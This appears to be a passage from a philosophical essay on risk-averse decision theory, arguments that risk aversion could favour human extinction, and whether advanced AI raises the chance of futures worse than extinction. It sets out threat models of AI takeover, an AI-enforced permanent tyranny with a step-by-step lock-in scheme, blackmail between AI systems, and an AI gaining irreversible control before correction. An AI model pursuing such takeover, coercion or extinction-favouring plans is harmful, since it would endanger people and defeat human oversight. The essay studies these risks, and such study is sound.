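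A defender of expected utility will reject the second premise. Pettigrew uses another of Sheila's trips to answer one objection to it. On the first day, she can see 49 species for certain, or gamble on seeing 100 if the migration hasn't started and none if it has. On the second day, she can again see 49 for certain, or gamble on seeing 100 if the migration has started and none if it hasn't. The second day's species would all be new to her. If Sheila is cautious and considers each day separately, she plays safe twice and sees 98 species. If she had gambled twice, she would have seen 100 either way, so her caution seems to have led her to a worse plan.

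Pettigrew replies that this depends on what she knew. If she knew that both choices were coming, she could work out that gambling on the first day would make the opposite gamble on the second day risk-free. She would then compare a certain 98 with a certain 100, and Buchak's rule would lead her to gamble both times. If she didn't know, she did nothing foolish. An expected utility maximiser whose evidence changes between two bets can also accept a pair that is sure to lose money, and nobody concludes that maximising expected utility is irrational.

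### Why the ranking reverses

These are the contributions of the four futures to the value of doing nothing, first under expected utility and then under Buchak's rule with k = 1.5:

| Future | Probability | Weight at k = 1.5 | Contribution to expected utility | Contribution at k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^-5 | 3.2 × 10^-8 | +100 trillion | +0.3 trillion |
| Middling | 0.99 | 0.985 | +0.1 trillion | +0.1 trillion |
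| Extinction | 0.01 | 0.015 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Long and miserable | 10^-7 | 1.5 × 10^-7 | −1 trillion | −1.5 trillion |
| Total | | | +99.1 trillion | −1.1 trillion |

The weight on the miserable future rises by only half, from 1 in 10 million to 1.5 in 10 million. The weight on the happy future falls by a factor of about 300, from 1 in 100,000 to about 3 in 100 million. Nearly all the value the longtermist assigned to human survival came from that unlikely happy future, so the miserable future is now the largest term in the sum.

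A donation to the Happy Future Fund slightly raises the probability of each of the three futures in which humanity survives. At k = 1.5, the greater chance of the happy future adds 4.8 million units and that of the middling one adds 1.5 million, while the greater chance of the miserable one subtracts 15.2 million. The donation therefore loses about 9 million units, and a donation to the Quiet End Foundation gains the same amount.

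This chooser values the present state of the world at −1.1 trillion and extinction at 10,000. The chooser would therefore also prefer certain human extinction within a century to humanity carrying on as it is, even though carrying on gives a 99 percent chance of a decent middling future.

### A threshold for extinction prevention

Pettigrew doesn't give a general condition for the reversal, but Buchak's rule yields a simple one if we reduce his four futures to three. Cardiff University's plain-language version of the argument already does this, with painless extinction, a trillion happy lives and a trillion miserable lives. Let the good future have utility U and probability g, let the miserable one have utility −U and probability s, and set extinction at 0. The risk-weighted expected utility is then

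U × [g^k − (1 − (1 − s)^k)].

Suppose that a project makes extinction slightly less likely, so that g and s both grow by the same small fraction t. The weight on the good future, g^k, grows by about k × t × g^k. The weight on misery, 1 − (1 − s)^k, grows by about k × t × s(1 − s)^(k−1). Cancelling k × t leaves the condition for the project to help:

g^k > s(1 − s)^(k−1).

At k = 1, this condition is just that the good future is more likely than the miserable one. When misery is very unlikely, (1 − s)^(k−1) is almost 1 and the condition is close to g^k > s. With Pettigrew's probabilities, g^k is 10^(−5k) and s is 10^-7, which are equal at k = 7/5 = 1.4. Including the middling future raises this value only to about 1.41.

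For several pairs of beliefs, the table gives the level of risk aversion above which preventing extinction is no longer worthwhile. The last column illustrates each level with the number of species Sheila would accept for certain instead of a 50% chance of 100.

| Chance of good future | Chance of misery | k at which prevention stops helping | Sheila's certain species |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1.4 | 38 |
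| 10% | 0.1% | 3.0 | 12 |
| 10% | 5% | 1.3 | 40 |
| 50% | 5% | 4.6 | 4 |
| 80% | 1% | about 22 | almost none |

In the first two rows the good future is a hundred times as likely as misery, yet the thresholds are far apart. So the ratio of the two probabilities, which matters most to an expected utility maximiser, doesn't settle the question for a risk-averse person. Someone who gives a good future a 50 percent chance and misery a 5 percent chance faces odds of ten to one, worse than the hundred to one of Pettigrew's donor, but would have to be extremely risk-averse to give up on preventing extinction.

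A high chance of extinction also lowers the threshold. Suppose survival is ten times as likely to go well as badly. If the chance of extinction is 45 percent, as in the row with 50 and 5 percent, the threshold is 4.6. If it is 90 percent, the good future has only about a 9 percent chance, and the threshold falls to just under 2. A person with k = 2 would then see no benefit in reducing the chance of extinction from 90 to 89 percent, because the good future would remain unlikely. The same person would strongly favor removing the danger altogether, since survival at ten-to-one odds is worth about 65 on a scale where the good future is worth 100. The threshold applies to small changes in the chance of extinction, which are all that most donors can hope to make.

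### How robust the result is

Pettigrew varies his assumptions to see whether the result survives. He starts with the values of the outcomes.

Including animals or digital minds doesn't help the longtermist. If this multiplies all the utilities by the same number, nothing changes, and if the extra minds exist only when humanity survives, the gap in favour of the Quiet End Foundation grows. The longtermist could be helped by a kind of value that good futures have and miserable ones lack without being any worse for it, such as great art and science, valued apart from the pleasure people take in them. For the Happy Future Fund to win, this would have to make the happy future about 2.5 times as valuable at k = 1.5, around 8 times at k = 1.6 and, in the same model, roughly 900 times at k = 2.

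One might instead think that human existence is good in itself, even in a miserable world. Pettigrew prefers to say that humans matter because of what they can do, such as loving one another and making things, which they never do in the miserable future. Two other suggestions are that people want humanity to continue and that earlier generations worked for the sake of their descendants. Pettigrew replies that people want it to continue in a way that is good on balance, and that earlier generations presumably did not work so that their descendants could be enslaved. Counting either consideration would therefore make the miserable future worse as well as the happy one better.

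He then varies the probabilities. He had put the chance of extinction this century at 1 in 100, while the philosopher Toby Ord puts it at 1 in 6. When k is 1.5 or more, the reversal holds whatever the chance of extinction. It also holds when each donation changes that chance by much more or much less than he first assumed.

The result is less robust if the charities also spend money on improving the future, should there be one. Pettigrew assumes that both do this equally well, making the happy future about twice as likely and the miserable one n times less likely. At k = 1.5, the Happy Future Fund becomes the better choice almost as soon as n exceeds 1. At k = 1.7, the Quiet End Foundation remains the better choice until n is nearly 5. For a more cautious donor, with k = 2, it remains the better choice until n is about 10.

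None of these checks varies the value of the middling future on its own, and the result is very sensitive to it. Pettigrew sets this value at 10^11, equal to ten excellent years for ten billion people. The miserable future has a utility of −10^19 and a chance of 1 in 10 million, so its expected badness is 10^12, ten times the value of the near-certain middling future. If the middling future were worth 7 × 10^11 instead, or about seventy excellent years each, the Happy Future Fund would be the better choice at k = 1.5. That value isn't far-fetched, since the middling category includes futures in which humanity lasts the full billion years with a mixture of happy and unhappy lives.

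Pettigrew's early draft valued the same category at 10^13, the equivalent of a thousand excellent years. With that value in the later model, the Happy Future Fund wins at every k up to about 200. The draft still reached the reversal because it made a different assumption about what the charities do. In the draft, the Happy Future Fund moves probability from extinction to the happy, middling and miserable futures in a ratio of 3 to 2 to 1. The miserable future starts at a probability of one in a billion, so a donation that makes it 10 percent more likely makes the happy future only 0.03 percent more likely. At k = 1.5, the value is about 9.980 trillion for doing nothing, 9.983 trillion for donating to the Quiet End Foundation and 9.979 trillion for donating to the Happy Future Fund.

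Pettigrew makes this assumption because an effort to make the future both long and happy may succeed only in making it long, and some efforts may even help bring about misery. He compares these efforts to research in which virologists make viruses more dangerous to prepare for natural mutations, at the risk that an engineered virus escapes or falls into the wrong hands. AI safety research might likewise give bad actors a blueprint by working out the most devastating uses of the technology. These are reasonable worries about particular projects, but they don't show that whenever the probability of extinction falls, a sixth of the reduction goes to misery.

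A risk-averse person can resist Pettigrew's conclusion without rejecting Buchak's rule or the utilitarian account of value if they believe that ordinary survival is worth a fair amount and that work against extinction adds little to the chance of lasting misery. Pettigrew's argument is stronger against longtermists who think that almost all the value of survival lies in a small chance of an astronomically good future.

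### Would cautious people accept the conclusion?

Much of the appeal of Buchak's rule comes from its fit with the choices of sensible, cautious people, such as Sheila's preference for the safe reserve. But almost everyone, including ordinary cautious people, would think it mad to end humanity to avoid a 1 in 10 million chance of a terrible future when a wonderful one was a hundred times as likely. If so, the rule seems to misdescribe the caution that made it appealing.

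Pettigrew doesn't think such reactions settle much. The longtermist's view already conflicts with common sense, because it favours a tiny chance of an enormous benefit over the near-certainty of saving children's lives. Effective altruists (people who try to use evidence and calculation to do the most good) often take pride in ignoring such intuitions. He also replies that ordinary people may reject the conclusion because they don't measure the value of the world by total pleasure minus total pain, in which case their reaction isn't evidence against the decision rule.

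I think the second reply only partly succeeds, because the conclusion doesn't require a full theory of pleasure and pain. Anyone who thinks the worst futures are as bad as the best are good can make the same calculation, and many people who accept this would still refuse to end humanity.

 

The shape of the risk function may be a simpler explanation for their refusal. Take r(x) = (x + x²)/2, which is halfway between expected utility and k = 2. With this function, Sheila would swap an 80 percent chance of 100 species for a certain 72, and an even chance of 100 for about 37. With k = 1.5, the figures are 72 and 35, so her choices on a birding trip would be nearly the same. But the halfway function only halves the weight of a 1 in 100,000 chance, while x^1.5 cuts it by a factor of about 300. With Pettigrew's numbers, the halfway function strongly favours the Happy Future Fund. Whether a cautious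 person should side with the Quiet End Foundation therefore depends on how they treat chances so small that they have probably never had to think about them, and we can't infer this from their everyday choices between moderately likely outcomes.

### Why a risk-averse person might not wait

Even someone who thinks humanity should eventually end might want to postpone extinction. Later generations could learn more about how the future is likely to go, and they might be able to prevent terrible futures elsewhere in the universe. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh use their two-planet case to show that Buchak's rule can undermine the second reason.

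In that case, ending humanity now was worth −2 at k = 2, and waiting for a technology that might let humanity empty the neighbouring planet as well was worth −15.5. The weights show why waiting comes out so much worse:

| Result of waiting | Probability | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour becomes a utopia | 35% | 0.35² = 0.1225 | +12.25 |
| Both planets empty | 50% | 0.85² − 0.35² = 0.60 | 0 |
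| Neighbour becomes a dystopia | 15% | 1 − 0.85² = 0.2775 | −27.75 |

Waiting halves the chance of both utopia and dystopia, but it cuts the weight on utopia from 0.49 to 0.1225 and the weight on dystopia only from 0.51 to 0.2775. Yet the chooser would most prefer both planets to be empty, which is worth 0, and only waiting makes that possible.

Decision theorists already knew that Buchak's rule can lead people to turn down free information. Buchak defends this because information may be misleading, but Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that this defence doesn't apply here, since a new ability can't mislead anyone. They contrast the case with the philosopher Bernard Williams's remark that anyone who truly took on all the suffering in the world would annihilate the planet, and other planets like it. A risk-averse advocate of extinction might instead choose to end life on Earth before gaining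 the ability to reach those other planets.

### Working on misery directly

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's main reply to Pettigrew is that a donor who fears a long miserable future has better options than extinction. At any level of risk aversion, they argue, it is better to move probability from misery to a decent future than to extinction. They suggest working against permanent totalitarianism, factory farming, war and poverty, which would also help people alive now and be easier to carry out than a plan to end the species.

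On Pettigrew's numbers, extinction is an inefficient protection against misery. A donation to the Quiet End Foundation raises the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and so removes about one part in 100,000 of the chance of misery. It also removes the same fraction of the chance of a happy future, which partly cancels the benefit. At k = 1.5, a project that worked directly on the causes of misery would do as much good by removing one part in 170,000 of the chance of misery.

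An advocate of extinction could answer that the causes of misery are hard to eliminate and may return, even centuries later, whereas extinction is permanent. This is a serious point over a billion years, and it would justify extinction if someone could bring it about cleanly. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that anyone could. Les Knight, the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, admits that his plan would need everyone to comply and no accidents. The remaining routes are violent or reckless, such as burning fossil fuels in the hope of a climate catastrophe, building weapons for a great-power war, or rushing to build advanced AI. Each could fail to kill everyone and leave the survivors worse off, in a hotter world without fuel reserves, in a world where war has destroyed cooperation, or under the control of machines.

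With Pettigrew's numbers and k = 1.5, a plan to end humanity stops being worthwhile if it adds one chance of lasting misery for every 17 million chances of extinction. No real method could be that reliable. A pessimist can tolerate more failures, because survival already looks dangerous to them. On the bleak odds of 10, 85 and 5 percent, with k = 2, one extra percentage point of misery cancels the benefit of about four extra points of extinction. Even this pessimist would have reason to oppose a reckless AI project unless it was at least four times as likely to kill everyone as to trap them in a future worse than extinction.

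## How advanced AI changes the chance of futures worse than extinction

To apply that four-to-one test, the pessimist needs a rough estimate of how likely AI is to cause lasting misery. AI could help a tyranny last indefinitely, and AI systems might themselves suffer. Powerful systems might also fight each other, or keep people alive in pursuit of a badly written goal. But AI could also reduce some of these dangers, and tyranny, war and animal suffering will continue if nobody builds it.

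### Soldiers, officials and taxpayers

Even a dictator depends on many people. Workers pay taxes, clerks run offices and police arrest dissidents, and any of them can do the job badly or refuse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this dependence keeps governments roughly in line with what people want, perhaps more than elections do. States that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. On this account, autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan invested in education and the rule of law, which helped both countries become democracies about two generations later.

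Advanced AI could remove a government's dependence on its citizens piece by piece. If machines do most of the work, a government can live on taxes from AI profits, and it loses less when its citizens are poor or badly educated. If machines also do the policing, the government no longer has to keep its security forces content, and no officer could refuse to fire on a crowd. Surveillance systems could detect a protest while its organisers were still planning it. If AI drafts and interprets the laws, they might become too complicated for ordinary people to contest.

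This could happen without anyone planning it. A state that hands more of its defence and administration to AI gains an advantage over rivals that don't, and leaders have reason to prefer officials that don't take bribes or form factions.

The main historical evidence comes from rentier states, whose governments rely on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their people. According to Kulveit and colleagues, citizens who pay no tax engage less in politics, and the government can use its wealth to buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. This precedent is reasonable but incomplete. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and stayed one afterwards, so good institutions can survive a government's loss of dependence on its citizens if they are strong enough beforehand. But a ruler with an automated army wouldn't need the human guards that even the richest oil monarch still needs.

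*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this account and a similar one by Kasirzadeh, objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This assumption matters a great deal to the risk of tyranny. If progress stopped after AI had replaced accountants but before it could replace riot police, rulers would have a new source of income but would still have to worry about mutiny.

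People could also lose influence without living in misery. In the milder version of the scenario, they could have less crime, less corruption and better public services, but the decisions that shape their society would no longer depend on them. In the harsher version, people can't afford land, energy or even food because AI systems use these resources more profitably, and humanity could go extinct.

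For the outcome to be worse than extinction, the regime also has to make people's lives terrible and keep them alive. Human societies have produced such regimes before, but those that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed because they needed humans to run them. Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to ideologies, arguing that fully anti-human ones rarely survived for long because they needed living people to spread them, and that AI systems could spread them without people.

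### How a tyranny could become permanent

Regimes have also ended because rulers died, their successors wanted different things, new inventions upset the balance of power, or foreigners invaded. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, argues that advanced AI could remove all these causes of change. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do roughly any intellectual work that people can. MacAskill draws on a longer argument by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman about how a dominant power could make a constitution last indefinitely:

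1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
2. Make every military and police machine obey the constitution, and watch for attempts to build machines that don't.
3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident or attack destroys them all.
4. Reload the original from time to time, to check that newer versions haven't drifted from the goal as they learned.

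MacAskill also imagines Stalin copying his mind, or training a close imitation of it, and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. A regime could design its subjects too. Most new beings would probably be AI systems, whose makers could choose their preferences, and the same might become possible for human children. A population designed to support its ruler would do so sincerely, so the regime wouldn't need to spy on anyone.

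Subjects designed to love their ruler might also be happy, which makes it harder to say how bad the result would be, since their world could then be better than extinction. MacAskill expects worse because he thinks people who seize total power are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, and so more likely to do things like torture their enemies for entertainment. This would make the whole future worse than extinction only if the victims' suffering outweighed everyone else's happiness.

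A regime doesn't need permanent control at the start. MacAskill describes leaders who can hold on for 10 years, use that time to secure the next 20, and use those to secure another 40. Whether this works over a billion years depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. The table gives three illustrative cases, each starting with a 10 percent chance of losing power in the first decade.

| Chance of losing power | Regime lasts 1,000 years | Regime lasts a billion years |
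|---|---|---|
| 10% in every decade | 1 in 38,000 | practically none |
| 10% in every period, each twice as long as the one before | about 48% | about 6% |
| 10% in the first period, halving each time the period doubles | 81% | 81% |

Historical regimes resemble the top row. MacAskill's argument requires something like the bottom row, in which each generation of technology makes the rulers safer than the last. He expects this because he thinks people will eventually have made every important invention, after which no new technology can surprise those in power.

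Nobody has tested whether AI could make a tyranny permanent, and no AI system has yet kept to one goal for even a few decades. *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in* describes its own treatment of the subject as "pretty hand-wavy". The argument also assumes that developers will be able to give an AI a precise goal and verify that the goal hasn't changed. If this proves impossible, a tyrant can't rely on an AI either. Permanent tyranny is therefore mainly a danger in worlds where people have learned to control AI, which also makes human extinction by AI less likely.

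MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread around their average. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth +100 or −100. Events that shifted the odds to about 79–21 in either direction would remove a third of the variance. The figure is his personal judgement of how much will be settled this century. It doesn't show whether the outcome will be good or bad, or how likely tyranny is. He calls a single dominant power "reasonably likely" in the decades after AGI, but gives no probability that its rule would be worse than extinction.

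### AI as a protection against tyranny

AI-enforced institutions could make a tyranny permanent, but they could also protect a free society. A military AI built to obey a constitution would refuse to help a president who tried to stay in office illegally, and its commander couldn't persuade, bribe or frighten it. MacAskill thinks that if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AI-enforced institutions on liberal principles, the country's founders might turn out to have shaped the very long-term future.

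Two countries could also sign a treaty and let AI enforce it. Each would need proof that all the other's military and police machines were built to obey the treaty. Getting that proof requires much better methods for reading an AI's goals from its internal workings. With that proof, neither country would need to fear that the other would cheat, and both would avoid war.

But this kind of protection works only if decent people install it first. MacAskill expects rapid AI progress to make one country, or a group of allies, far more powerful than the rest, because even a small lead could grow quickly. He also expects leaders to build surveillance systems for defensible reasons, such as stopping terrorists from making biological weapons, and the same systems would help them stay in power. An AI that enforced good laws would also enforce the mistakes in them. If parents and companies could design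 the next generation to share their moral views, the world might lose one way that morality has improved, because new generations would no longer grow up to disagree with older ones.

A balance of power might prevent a worldwide dictatorship without any such agreement. If defending territory became much easier than attacking it, perhaps because each group controlled distant star systems, no ruler could conquer the others, but nobody could free the subjects of a cruel ruler either.

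### Suffering in digital minds

A digital mind is a computer system that has conscious experiences. Nobody knows whether such systems are possible. If they are, some might suffer. For this reason, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called in 2021 for a moratorium on creating artificial consciousness.

A company might train a system to do office work or write software and accidentally give it feelings. Its developers might not notice, or might not believe the system if it complained. They could then run millions of copies, some doing monotonous tasks around the clock. Training might be painful too, if the signals that correct a system's behaviour feel like punishment.

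Mistreatment of digital minds is more worrying than other kinds of mistreatment because it could happen on a much larger scale. *Digital Minds*, a research agenda, explains that digital minds could soon outnumber humans because they are easy to copy. Electronic circuits are also much faster than neurons, so a digital mind might experience many lifetimes in a few hours. To fit one eighty-year life into an hour, it would have to run about 700,000 times as fast as a human brain. The philosophers Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley warn that total digital suffering could quickly come to far exceed the suffering of living creatures.

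A future could look prosperous to every human in it and still be worse than extinction. For example, ten billion people with an average welfare of +5 might be served by digital minds with as much total capacity for welfare as 100 billion people. If the digital minds' welfare averages −0.6 per human-equivalent, their total is −60 billion, which outweighs the humans' +50 billion.

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in early 2025, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The survey counted only digital minds with at least roughly the welfare capacity of a typical human. Respondents put the chance that someone will eventually create such minds at 73 percent, with median estimates of 20 percent by 2030, 50 percent by 2050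 and 65 percent by 2100.

Asked to assume that a machine-learning system becomes the first digital mind by 2040, the median respondent expected digital minds together to match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years. Companies would make 65 percent of them, by the median estimate. The median estimate of the share created on purpose was 37 percent, but one large group thought almost all would be intentional and another thought almost none would be. Intent matters because a company that doesn't know it is creating minds has no reason to make them happy.

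Under the same assumption, 52 survey respondents predicted the collective welfare of digital minds ten years after the first one, on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), with 4 as roughly neutral. The median answer was 5 and the mean was 4.4, but 20 percent expected collective welfare to be negative.

That 20 percent is the share of respondents whose overall expectation was negative, not the probability of mass suffering. Someone who thought digital minds had a 70 percent chance of great happiness and a 30 percent chance of equally great misery would have given a positive answer, although this is the same gamble to reject under Buchak's rule at k = 2. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how much weight the experts give to the worst outcomes. It also covers only ten years, and conditions could improve or worsen greatly afterwards.

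Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. A larger and more representative survey of AI researchers, which Caviola also worked on, gave a similar median estimate of a 50 percent chance by 2050, and members of the American public agreed. This agreement is weak evidence because researchers have no accepted theory of consciousness on which to base a forecast. According to *Digital Minds in 2025*, Patrick Butlin and collaborators have published a method for assessing AI systems against indicators taken from several theories, and Jack Lindsey and others have run experiments on whether language models can report on their own internal states. Both kinds of work could help people recognise a digital mind, but neither can show directly that a system is in pain.

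### Could digital minds be happy?

The survey's respondents also gave reasons for optimism. Developers could design minds to enjoy their work, and might have commercial reasons to if happier systems proved more stable or productive. Training might link success with pleasant feelings. A digital mind might be able to change the parts of itself that cause distress, which an animal can't do.

These possibilities require someone to act, whereas neglect requires no effort. The owner of a profitable system that does its job well has no reason to investigate how it feels. Respondents to Caviola and Saad's survey expected the public to greatly underestimate digital minds' capacity for welfare. They thought moderate support for basic protections might develop within a decade of the first digital mind, but that support for full civil rights would stay limited. When Caviola and Saad published the survey,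 they knew of no government that had a plan for the arrival of digital minds.

On the other hand, farmed animals can't speak up for themselves, but most respondents expected a sizable number of digital minds to keep claiming that they had experiences or deserved legal protection. People may not know whether to believe them. Companies could train a system to deny feelings it has, and a system without feelings could learn from human writing to claim that it suffers.

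The respondents leaned slightly towards a moratorium on digital minds until 2040. Supporters thought it would give people time to prepare, and might indirectly help AI safety. Opponents worried that it would delay work on making such minds safe, and that the minds might eventually be created when the stakes were higher. Also, if digital minds can arise as a by-product of useful AI, a moratorium that bans only deliberate attempts will miss many of them, and one that covers accidents may have to restrict much of AI research.

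Developers want to monitor powerful AI systems, restrict them and shut them down if necessary, but these precautions could harm the systems if they have feelings. Alignment, which gives a system goals that fit with human values, could ease this conflict between safety and the systems' welfare, because a system that shares its developers' goals needs less coercion.

### Threats between AI systems

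A threat by one powerful AI system against another could lead to a future worse than extinction, even though people make threats hoping not to carry them out. A blackmailer has a reason to threaten whatever its target would hate most, and if the target cares about suffering, the obvious threat is to create suffering.

Suppose one AI system demands 30 units of resources from another and threatens to create a vast number of suffering digital minds if the other refuses. The target counts that suffering as a loss of 60 units, so it should comply if it thinks the threat is more than 50 percent likely to be sincere. The blackmailer expects four targets out of five to comply, and carrying out the threat against the fifth would use up 10 units. A threat therefore gains it 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 10 = 22 units on average. It will make such threats even though one in five ends in the suffering, which is a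 loss for both sides.

Human blackmailers face the same incentives, but they often bluff, and their victims know it. An AI system might be able to prove that it isn't bluffing by letting its target inspect its code. The target could try to prove that it never gives in, which would discourage a blackmailer that learned this before committing to its threat. But if each side commits before learning of the other's commitment, the blackmailer carries out the threat.

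Developers could try to limit the damage from blackmail by giving an AI a surrogate goal. For example, they might make the system care as much about the destruction of some worthless object as it does about the suffering of its people. Threatening the object would then work equally well for a blackmailer, and if negotiations failed, nobody would get hurt. This works only if the surrogate goal survives as the system learns and changes, and if potential blackmailers believe the system has it.

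AI-enforced treaties could also make conflict less likely than it is among humans. Governments sometimes fight because they misjudge each other's strength or don't trust each other to keep a bargain. AI systems that could verify each other's capabilities and promises would have less reason to misjudge or distrust each other. A strong defence can keep an attacker out of a country or a star system, but it helps less against blackmail, because a blackmailer can create its victims on its own territory.

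For threats between AI systems to lead to a future worse than extinction, there would have to be more than one very powerful system, with conflicting goals, a willingness to make threats, and the means to create or capture beings that can suffer. We can only guess whether all these conditions would hold. Bargaining theory can show that such a disaster is possible, but not how often systems built by real companies would behave this way.

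### Goals that are nearly right

An AI that gained control of the world might kill people for the resources they use if it did not care about them. If it cared about them in slightly the wrong way, it might instead keep them alive in terrible conditions, which someone who fears futures worse than extinction could find more frightening.

Suppose an AI has 100 units of resources. A good life takes 10 units and has a welfare of +10, while bare survival takes 1 unit and has a welfare of −1. An AI that maximises human welfare creates ten good lives, with a total welfare of +100. One that maximises the number of living people creates a hundred lives of bare survival, with a total of −100. An AI whose goals don't involve people uses the resources for something else, and the total is 0.

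The designers of the second AI made it value human survival but not quality of life. More alignment work can therefore increase the chance of misery if it moves a system from indifference to a partly right goal, and reduce that chance if it moves the system from a partly right goal to a fully right one.

It isn't clear that a real mistake would produce an AI that preserves human survival but nothing else people value. Current AI systems learn about human wishes from large amounts of text, and almost any description of a good life mentions more than survival. A system that learned many human values slightly wrongly might produce a strange but tolerable world. Developers could also discover a bad mistake while the system was still weak enough for them to correct it. The danger is greatest if a system gains irreversible control before anyone has seen how it behaves when nobody can stop it.

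The result could also be worse than extinction even if no humans were left. MacAskill thinks an AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably build a growing civilisation, and its members might suffer.

### What continues without advanced AI

A world that never builds advanced AI would still have tyrants. MacAskill's historical examples include the crusade of 1209 to 1229 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, which killed about 200,000 people, and Stalin's Great Terror, which killed about a million. Some of the effects lasted, as the Cathar religion had disappeared from Europe by 1350 and never recovered. But the crusaders and Stalin died, and later rulers acted differently.

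Regimes like these could recur for as long as humanity exists without making its whole history worse than extinction. If one person in five always lived under a miserable tyranny and the other four had decent lives, the miserable lives would have to be more than four times as bad as the decent ones were good for the total to be negative. Wars can kill enormous numbers of people, but without advanced technology it is hard to see how wars or tyrannies could make nearly everyone miserable for a billion years.

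Counting animals could change that conclusion. Suppose there are three farmed animals for every person and the average person's welfare is +1. Total welfare is then negative if the average farmed animal's welfare is below about −0.33, even before counting wild animals. Someone who accepts numbers like these thinks that the present world is worse than an empty one, and that a long future without AI could be much worse if it resembles the present. Advanced AI might help by making good meat substitutes cheap or by finding ways to relieve suffering in nature. It might also make factory farms more efficient and help people take them to other planets. The outcome would depend mostly on whether people with access to the technology cared about animals.

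Human extinction would end animal farming, but wild animals would remain and other civilisations might follow. MacAskill thinks that if most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. Even if none did, he gives aliens about a 50 percent chance of eventually settling our part of the cosmos. If both chances are 50 percent, the region has only a 25 percent chance of staying empty. He therefore thinks preventing human extinction could be worth about 75 percent less than it first seems, if the replacements would be as good as humans on average. The replacements could also be miserable, so extinction offers a pessimist less protection against long miserable futures than it seems to.

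### Which way each route points

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050. Among experts, 57.5 percent expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive, compared with 69.8 percent of superforecasters and 42 percent of the public.

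These results suggest that the technology behind these dangers may well arrive this century, but they don't give the chance of a future worse than extinction. The question put to the panel covered one country over 20 years, and a panellist who expected great prosperity with a 1 percent chance of permanent horror could honestly have answered "very positive". The digital minds survey and MacAskill's variance estimate don't give that chance either, so any figure that risk-averse choosers use for it in their calculations is an assumption.

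It is easier to judge whether advanced AI raises or lowers the chance of such futures than to judge by how much. Digital suffering is the clearest case. It requires computers that can feel, so building advanced AI can only raise the chance of it, even if most digital minds turn out to be happy. The size of the increase is very uncertain because it depends on whether computers can be conscious, which is unknown.

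AI probably also raises the chance of a tyranny that lasts for millions of years. Without AI, such a tyranny is very unlikely because rulers die and their subjects disobey, so AI can remove little of this risk but could add much more. This conclusion is less certain if AI would otherwise arrive later under a worse government, because a free society that built it first might prevent that. There is also much better evidence that AI weakens the limits on rulers than that the resulting regime would make life worse than no life at all.

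Advanced AI could also make futures worse than extinction more likely through threats between AI systems or through AI goals that are nearly correct, but the support for this is much weaker. Both dangers require systems far more powerful and independent than today's, and the arguments for them consist of simple models like the ones above. Although AI-enforced treaties might prevent more war than AI conflict causes, they would mostly prevent human wars, which are terrible but not worse than extinction.

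The evils that AI might reduce are therefore mostly limited in time or scale, while those it might cause include some that may have no such limits. The main exception is animal suffering. Someone who thinks the suffering of farmed and wild animals already makes the world worse than an empty one can reasonably believe that advanced AI might prevent a future worse than extinction, though developing a cheap substitute for meat may not require superintelligence.

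## Building and not building compared under risk aversion

A fair comparison of building and not building advanced AI has to include everything that could happen under each option. Building it probably raises the chance of some futures worse than extinction, but it would also change the chances of extinction and of a good future, and a world without it has dangers of its own. So the higher chance of futures worse than extinction doesn't by itself show that a risk-averse person should oppose building it.

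Some opponents of building accept that not building also has risks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, and notes that many experts see around a 10 percent chance that future AI causes human extinction. It concedes that the treaty would deprive the world of some useful AI and open some routes to authoritarian rule, but argues that the present course carries a greater risk of such rule.

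This section compares a world that builds advanced AI with one that doesn't. A company that stops on its own faces a different choice, because its rivals may carry on and its decision has only a slight effect on the likely outcome.

### Comparing two prospects level by level

Buchak's rule starts from the worst outcome and adds each further gain, weighted by the risk function of the chance of getting at least that much. We can therefore compare two prospects one step of utility at a time. Let B be the chance that building reaches a given step and N the chance that not building reaches it. Then

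value of building − value of not building = the sum, over all steps, of [r(B) − r(N)] × the height of the step.

If the utilities vary continuously, the sum becomes an integral.

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) gives the example of a bet with an even chance of losing 100 or winning 200. Its expected utility is 50, compared with 0 for refusing. Refusing guarantees the 100 units between −100 and 0, while accepting gives only a 50 percent chance of them. With r(x) = x², that chance gets a weight of 0.25, so accepting loses 100 × (1 − 0.25) = 75 on those units. It gains 200 × 0.25 = 50 on the 200 units above 0, which are possible only by accepting. The bet is therefore worth 25 less than refusing.

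If one option has at least as good a chance as the other of reaching each step, no two terms in the sum have opposite signs, and that option ranks at least as high whatever the risk function. Attitudes to risk can change the ranking only if each option is more likely than the other to reach at least one step. In practice, that usually means one option is more likely to avoid the worst outcome and the other is more likely to reach the best.

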